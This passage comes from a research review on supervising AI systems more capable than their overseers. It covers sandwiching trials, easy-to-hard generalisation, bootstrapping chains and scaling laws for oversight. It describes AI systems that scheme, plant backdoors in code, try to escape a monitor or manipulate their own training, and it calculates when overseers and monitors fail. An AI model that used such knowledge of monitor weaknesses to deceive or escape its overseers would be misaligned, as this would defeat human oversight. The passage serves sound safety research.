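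The researchers preregistered a prediction that, as in the first sandwiching trial, people with the model would do better than the model alone. People scored 55% without help and 71% after talking to the model, but the model alone scored 75%. The four-point difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007).

In the conversation records, the model's direct answer was wrong on 192 occasions, and participants still got the question right on 72 of them, which gained them about 9 points. On the other questions, they must have moved away from the right answer often enough to lose about 13. In 20 of the 72 successes, participants hadn't caught an error, because the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, they drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, so good questioning is possible.

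Half of the participants read an argument for each answer before the conversation began. This made them less inclined to move towards the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, but didn't improve accuracy overall. A bonus for questioning the model well had no measurable effect. In a second study, participants checked a model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in the answers, even false ones.

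The researchers also looked again at the records of the first sandwiching trial. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than people who exchanged one or none, and a repeat of the trial found the same pattern. This suggests that part of the ten-point lead came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. People may also have asked more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. In that trial, the average person and the model were equally accurate on the exam questions when working alone, so each could fill gaps in the other's knowledge, but people have less to add as models improve.

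A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Confirmation bias* summarises, found that people working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. So a ranking that puts "a person questioning the model" above "the model alone" may hold while the person and the model are similarly capable, and reverse once the model pulls ahead, as it does on uncheckable tasks.

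The participants were paid volunteers who spent about seven minutes on each question, and their assistant is now several generations old. Trained reviewers might be less swayed by the model's reputation. But any supervisor who leans towards the model's answers will tend to repeat its mistakes, and training on those labels rewards the mistakes. Small models that label data without seeing the student's answers can't reproduce this effect. Debates in which the researchers assign a false answer half the time don't show it either, because the judges have no reason to favour one side.

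### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Supporters of the argument also have experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation, which test whether a model that learns only from easy problems also does well on hard ones. If it does, people could supervise the problems they can judge reliably, and the model could apply what it learned to harder ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school science, university science, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, using open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They define the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

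SGR = (easy − unsupervised) ÷ (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are for hard test questions, and they differ in whether the model learned from easy examples, no examples or hard examples. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 48% after easy ones and 50% after hard ones, the SGR is (48 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40), or 80%. The formula is similar to the one for PGR, but its baseline is the large model without supervision instead of the supervisor.

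The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, and on the university questions it stayed near 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ten easy examples in the prompt were often enough. Easy data could even work better than hard data when the hard labels contained more mistakes, for example 20% against 10% for the easy ones. Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that hardly depends on difficulty.

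The result weakens as the examples get easier relative to the test questions. The SGR on university questions was close to 100% with high-school questions as examples, 74% with questions for 13-year-olds, and 57% with questions for eight-year-olds. Part of the drop may come from the change of dataset, but it is still a reason for caution about extrapolating, since nobody knows how much harder an unsolved research problem is than the hardest question that people can label. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort could label. They also couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the test questions.

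On the chess puzzles, training on easy problems didn't help with the hardest ones, so easy-to-hard generalisation can fail even when gold labels exist for both.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3 of five difficulty levels. The evaluator then judged attempts at level 4 and 5 problems without being given the answers. The researchers used it to pick the best of many attempts, or used its scores as the reward for further training. In some cases, models trained on this reward did better than models trained on answers from all five levels. On a test of 500 problems covering every level, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% by using the evaluator to weigh 1,024 attempts per problem.

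Sun and colleagues expect this because judging a solution is easier than finding one. That is plainly true in mathematics, but on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task judging itself goes wrong, so the assumption that made the method work is the one most likely to fail. The paper compares its unlabelled hard problems to unsolved problems in mathematics, but a level 5 problem has a known answer and a solution built from familiar steps.

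Even tasks described as "hard to verify" are often only mildly so. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) trains models on both easy- and hard-to-verify mathematics problems. A competent mathematician could grade the hard-to-verify ones in moments, but their correct answers can take too many forms for a rule-based program to match.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked whether the datasets behind such results were too convenient. They looked at easy-to-hard training and at methods that use no labels at all, and named three properties that the usual datasets have and real ones may lack:

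- **Truth is the most prominent pattern.** In their harder versions, a character in the question endorses one of two solutions at random, or one solution has extra punctuation. In a set of political claims, the speaker's leaning competes with factual accuracy.
- **Right and wrong examples are balanced.** Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, so the team also trained on sets of commands that were 99% or 100% safe.
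- **Every question has an answer.** The team mixed arithmetic problems with political opinions to see whether methods would be confident about the first and unsure about the second.

No method did well reliably on any of the three. On the datasets with two competing patterns, most methods found whichever was more prominent to the model, even when the prompt asked for the other. Combining several predictors, or mixing easy-to-hard training with label-free methods, helped only partly. The models had 8 and 70 billion parameters, and larger ones might cope better. But this is direct evidence for the worry about selection, because the team changed only the convenient features of familiar tasks and the methods got worse. The team could see this only because it had kept labels for the test set. On an uncheckable task, it could not have told whether a model had learned to recognise truth or political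 leaning.

### Closer proxies and predictions made in advance

Better proxies can answer some of these objections. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ended, or tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise for a non-expert but easy for an expert. The second option is a form of sandwiching. For example, a non-expert might judge whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion, and specialists would then settle the matter. Unlike crisp tasks, these tasks involve disagreement and lack clear criteria. But they are still a selected sample, because they leave out every question that the specialists also get wrong.

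Researchers could also order proxies by fuzziness and track how a method's lead changes. Suppose a method leads by 14 points on formal proofs, 9 on informal arguments and 4 on the interpretation of experiments. It wins on every proxy, but researchers shouldn't expect it to win on a fuzzier task. A method that leads by 4 points on all three would be the safer choice, even though its average lead is lower.

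A stricter test is to predict how methods will rank on a new checkable task, and explain why, before measuring. The studies already suggest several such predictions. Debate should lose its lead where the critic is no better than the judge. The confidence term should lose its lead where students can easily predict the supervisor's labels. Human help should stop improving a model's accuracy once the person knows nothing the model doesn't.

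The simplest prediction is that methods will rank in the same order as on the earlier tasks, so the informative results are those where an explanation correctly predicts a reversal. If an explanation predicts a reversal in eight cases, it would be right in seven or more by luck about 3.5% of the time, and in all eight once in 256 times. The prediction has to be made before the results are known. The Modulo study predicted in advance that the earlier result would carry over, and it was wrong, which makes its finding much harder to explain away than a ranking interpreted afterwards.

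Researchers can test some of the conditions in such explanations without gold labels. For example, they can measure how well a student predicts held-out labels from its supervisor, as easily on an uncheckable task as on any other. High agreement may mean that the student is copying its supervisor or that both are right, but low agreement shows that the student isn't simply copying. Researchers can't measure the critic's advantage over the judge in this way.

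Even if an explanation of why the methods work predicted results well, researchers could test those predictions only on checkable tasks, so they would be extrapolating the explanation instead of the methods. That is an improvement if the explanation includes conditions that researchers can look for in the uncheckable task. The methods could still fail if they depend on a condition that is present in every checkable task and that nobody has thought to vary.

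## Can a validated system label the next, harder level?

People may be able to judge a system slightly better than they are, even if they can't judge one far above them. If they can validate that system, it could supply labels for a slightly stronger one, which could supply labels for the next, and so on up to levels where people can't check anything themselves. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It replaces one large extrapolation from checkable to uncheckable tasks with many small ones, and the labels from each validated system serve as gold labels do in an experiment.

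### From iterated amplification to automated alignment research

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed an early version called iterated amplification. A person answers a question with help from several copies of an AI assistant, each working on a part of it. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer on its own, and copies of the improved assistant help the person with harder questions. The method needs no outside measure of a good answer, but a person with several copies must do better than one copy alone, even if only by a little.

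The experiment used five small computing tasks. One asked where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the system needs two answers about 16 shuffles, each of which needs two answers about 8. The assistant learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the right answers. Its accuracy fell slightly at each level of difficulty, because answering a harder question correctly requires correct answers to several easier ones. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split up the questions, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can break down real problems this way.

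Later versions added more inspection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which a person working with copies of the model also examines it whenever it changes. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out a larger plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, validate it, and then use vast amounts of computing to "iteratively align superintelligence". To test the process, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

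Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as it looks in 2026. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align the next generation, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do less of the work with each generation, until their role resembles that of a funding body reviewing its grants.

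The label here is a judgment of a whole system, and it has to cover more than safety, because a harmless system can still be a poor judge of its successor. Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

So far, automated alignment research has succeeded most clearly on problems where results can be scored. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make bootstrapping possible on unscored problems.

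### Two models between supervisor and student

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, where students with much weaker supervisors had closed little of the gap to their ceiling. They put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, and each model labelled puzzles for the next larger one.

On chess, accuracy flattened as the student grew under direct supervision but kept rising with the chain, and PGR improved most for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, the same approach gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. On those tasks, unlike on chess, PGR didn't fall as the gap in size grew, so splitting the gap into smaller steps could help little. Burns and colleagues conclude that naive bootstrapping alone won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

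In the chess experiment, the researchers scored each intermediate model against gold labels, so they could see that nothing had gone wrong along the way. They also needed gold labels to learn that a chain of intermediate models was worth using on chess but not on reward modelling. Above human level, a developer would have to decide whether to use a chain, and whether to approve each intermediate model, without gold labels.

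### When a better model is a worse teacher

Later tests of bootstrapping have given conflicting results. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They first trained the smallest model to be an expert, using problems with known answers. A student model then attempted problems and was trained on the probabilities the expert gave to each piece of its text. The researchers compared students that learned directly from this small expert with students at the end of a chain of models.

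| Student's size (parameters) | Accuracy, direct from the smallest expert | Accuracy, through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

All five chains ended slightly below direct training, as did three more with a different training signal. The differences are mostly about a point and come from single runs, so they don't show that chains do harm in general, but there is no sign of a benefit.

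In two comparisons, a developer who validated each system by its own performance would have picked the worse teacher. An intermediate model in the chain, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 53.0% on the test, against 39.8% for the small expert, but its student did slightly worse than the expert's. In the other comparison, a supervisor that scored 66.0% produced a student that reached 73.8%, while a smaller supervisor that scored 63.6% produced one that reached 77.5%.

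Bao and colleagues also found that when a student's true accuracy began to fall late in training, its score from the teacher kept rising. Without gold labels, training would have seemed to be going well.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues had more success on chess puzzles, with a chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Without filtering, the chain reached 39.1%, against 38.1% for direct supervision. When both used the team's filter, which keeps only the labels that a small network rates as trustworthy, the chain reached 48.2% and direct supervision 44.1%. The chain's lead with the filter had been only 1.5 points at 4 billion parameters. But the filter works on the activations of one particular supervisor, so each new supervisor in a chain would need its own filter and more gold labels to train it.

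In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model labelled harder and harder problems for itself. On a grid route-finding task, it combined answers to smaller problems, and the share of correct labels fell from 99.1% in the first round to 93.8% in the twelfth. If the share kept falling by about half a per cent of its value each round, it would be about 60% after 100 rounds. On another task, where the model labelled the harder problems directly, the share fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. The researchers measured these rates after training, against reference answers.

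Two smaller studies found partial benefits from using intermediate models. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), adding an intermediate model improved the student's performance and made it less likely to mislead its supervisor, perhaps because the intermediate model's knowledge covered cases that the weakest model's didn't. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini preserved some of the larger model's accuracy, but the weak supervisor still degraded it too much.

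### How often an overseer wins

These chains test whether labels improve a student that isn't trying to fool anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied overseers facing an opponent that tries to fool them. They had language models of different strengths play four games against each other and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time.

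| Game | The overseer's task | What changes with general ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden malicious function | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
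| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The success rates in the last column are for stepwise oversight, in which each model that passes becomes the overseer of a stronger one. They assume the best number of steps for each game and generally fall as the gap widens. Debate levels off near 50%, and its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

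If G is the overseer's rating in a game and H is the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Stepwise oversight succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of winning each step. Smaller steps make each win more likely but add more chances to lose. In one of their example settings, the final opponent is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. Each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides, and an overseer is 200 points better at the game than an equally capable opponent. With n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is 500 ÷ n − 200.

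| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Splitting the gap helps only a little here, and ten steps are much worse than one. But if the overseer has a 1,000-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the final opponent is 1,000 points more capable, using six steps instead of one raises the chance of success from 50% to 95%. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single step seems to be best. Bootstrapping therefore depends on finding forms of oversight that strongly favour the overseer.

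The percentages for the four games rest on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and assumed that the steps are independent and that the trends in the ratings continue at higher levels of ability. They told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid the working ones better. The percentages are a poor forecast for real systems, but the same calculation could use ratings from more realistic tests.

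### Errors that add up and errors that repeat

Even a very good chance at each step becomes a poor one over many steps. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of an unnoticed failure, meaning that the assessors approve a system that is misaligned or a bad judge. If ten steps are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

To keep the total at 5%, the chance at each step would have to be about 0.5%.

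The steps wouldn't be independent, though. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error:

- Agents may have the same weights, architecture and training data, and those that learned from the same reward model pick up its biases.
- Human reviewers have biases in common.
- Research projects share assumptions and methods, such as one theory of how agents behave.

Shared errors make a second check much less useful. Suppose each new system has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and two reviewers each miss a quarter of the flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw in 1.25% of steps, and at least once in about 12% of ten-step chains. If they miss the same flaws, the figures are 5% and about 40%, the same as with one reviewer. An agent and its successor from the same developer could easily share blind spots, and people may not have time to check thoroughly themselves. According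 to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no known literature on scaling human oversight to the amount of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of a failure. If a single cause decided the outcome of all ten steps, the chance that at least one fails would be 5% instead of 40%. But people would have to estimate that 5% from the steps they can check, and a blind spot that matters only above human level would not show up in those steps. Even if the errors were random, five successes in five checkable steps would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

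The failure rate may also rise with each step. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to get harder to supervise as agents produce more complex work and have more ways to misbehave. If the chance of an unnoticed failure started at 5% and rose by two percentage points at each step, the chance of at least one in ten steps would be 78%. The errors can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every earlier finding that ruled this out would fail at once. Once the assessors have approved a bad system, that system helps to judge the next one.

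### What people would have to show at the last level they can check

People can validate a system they can still judge, but bootstrapping also requires that system to choose a sound successor, which must then choose another. People would have to gather evidence of this ability while experts can still score the results.

Researchers should test the system as a labeller separately from its own performance, because in the study by Bao and colleagues a better-performing model was sometimes a worse teacher. For automated alignment research, this means giving the system successors with known flaws and counting how many it approves. If 20% of real successors have a serious flaw, keeping unnoticed failures to 0.5% per step requires the system to miss no more than 2.5% of the flawed successors. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 120 flawed successors with no misses. That is expensive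 but possible with small models, and the test covers only the kinds of flaw researchers know how to plant.

Researchers should also test a whole chain below human level, without looking at gold labels until the end. They should fix the number of steps, the filter and the rule for stopping training beforehand, then check whether the final student beats one trained with direct supervision and whether errors grow from step to step. None of the chains described here was tested this way. Burns and colleagues scored the intermediate models while developing the method, Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed gold labels for their filter, and Bao and colleagues passed on the best version of each model, apparently judged by held-out accuracy.

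The overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent should be large at the last checkable level, and it shouldn't be shrinking. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from general ability than the reviewers did, so an advantage at human level could disappear a few steps later. Researchers could also measure how often the system, its successor and the human reviewers miss the same flaws, and bring in assessors with different training if they often do.

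Some testing can continue above human level because gold labels remain available in some domains. For example, a proof checker can score the labels that a superhuman system gives to mathematical claims, and a developer could stop the chain at the first system that gets too many wrong. A system that passes could still be wrong about whether its successor is safe, which no checker can verify.
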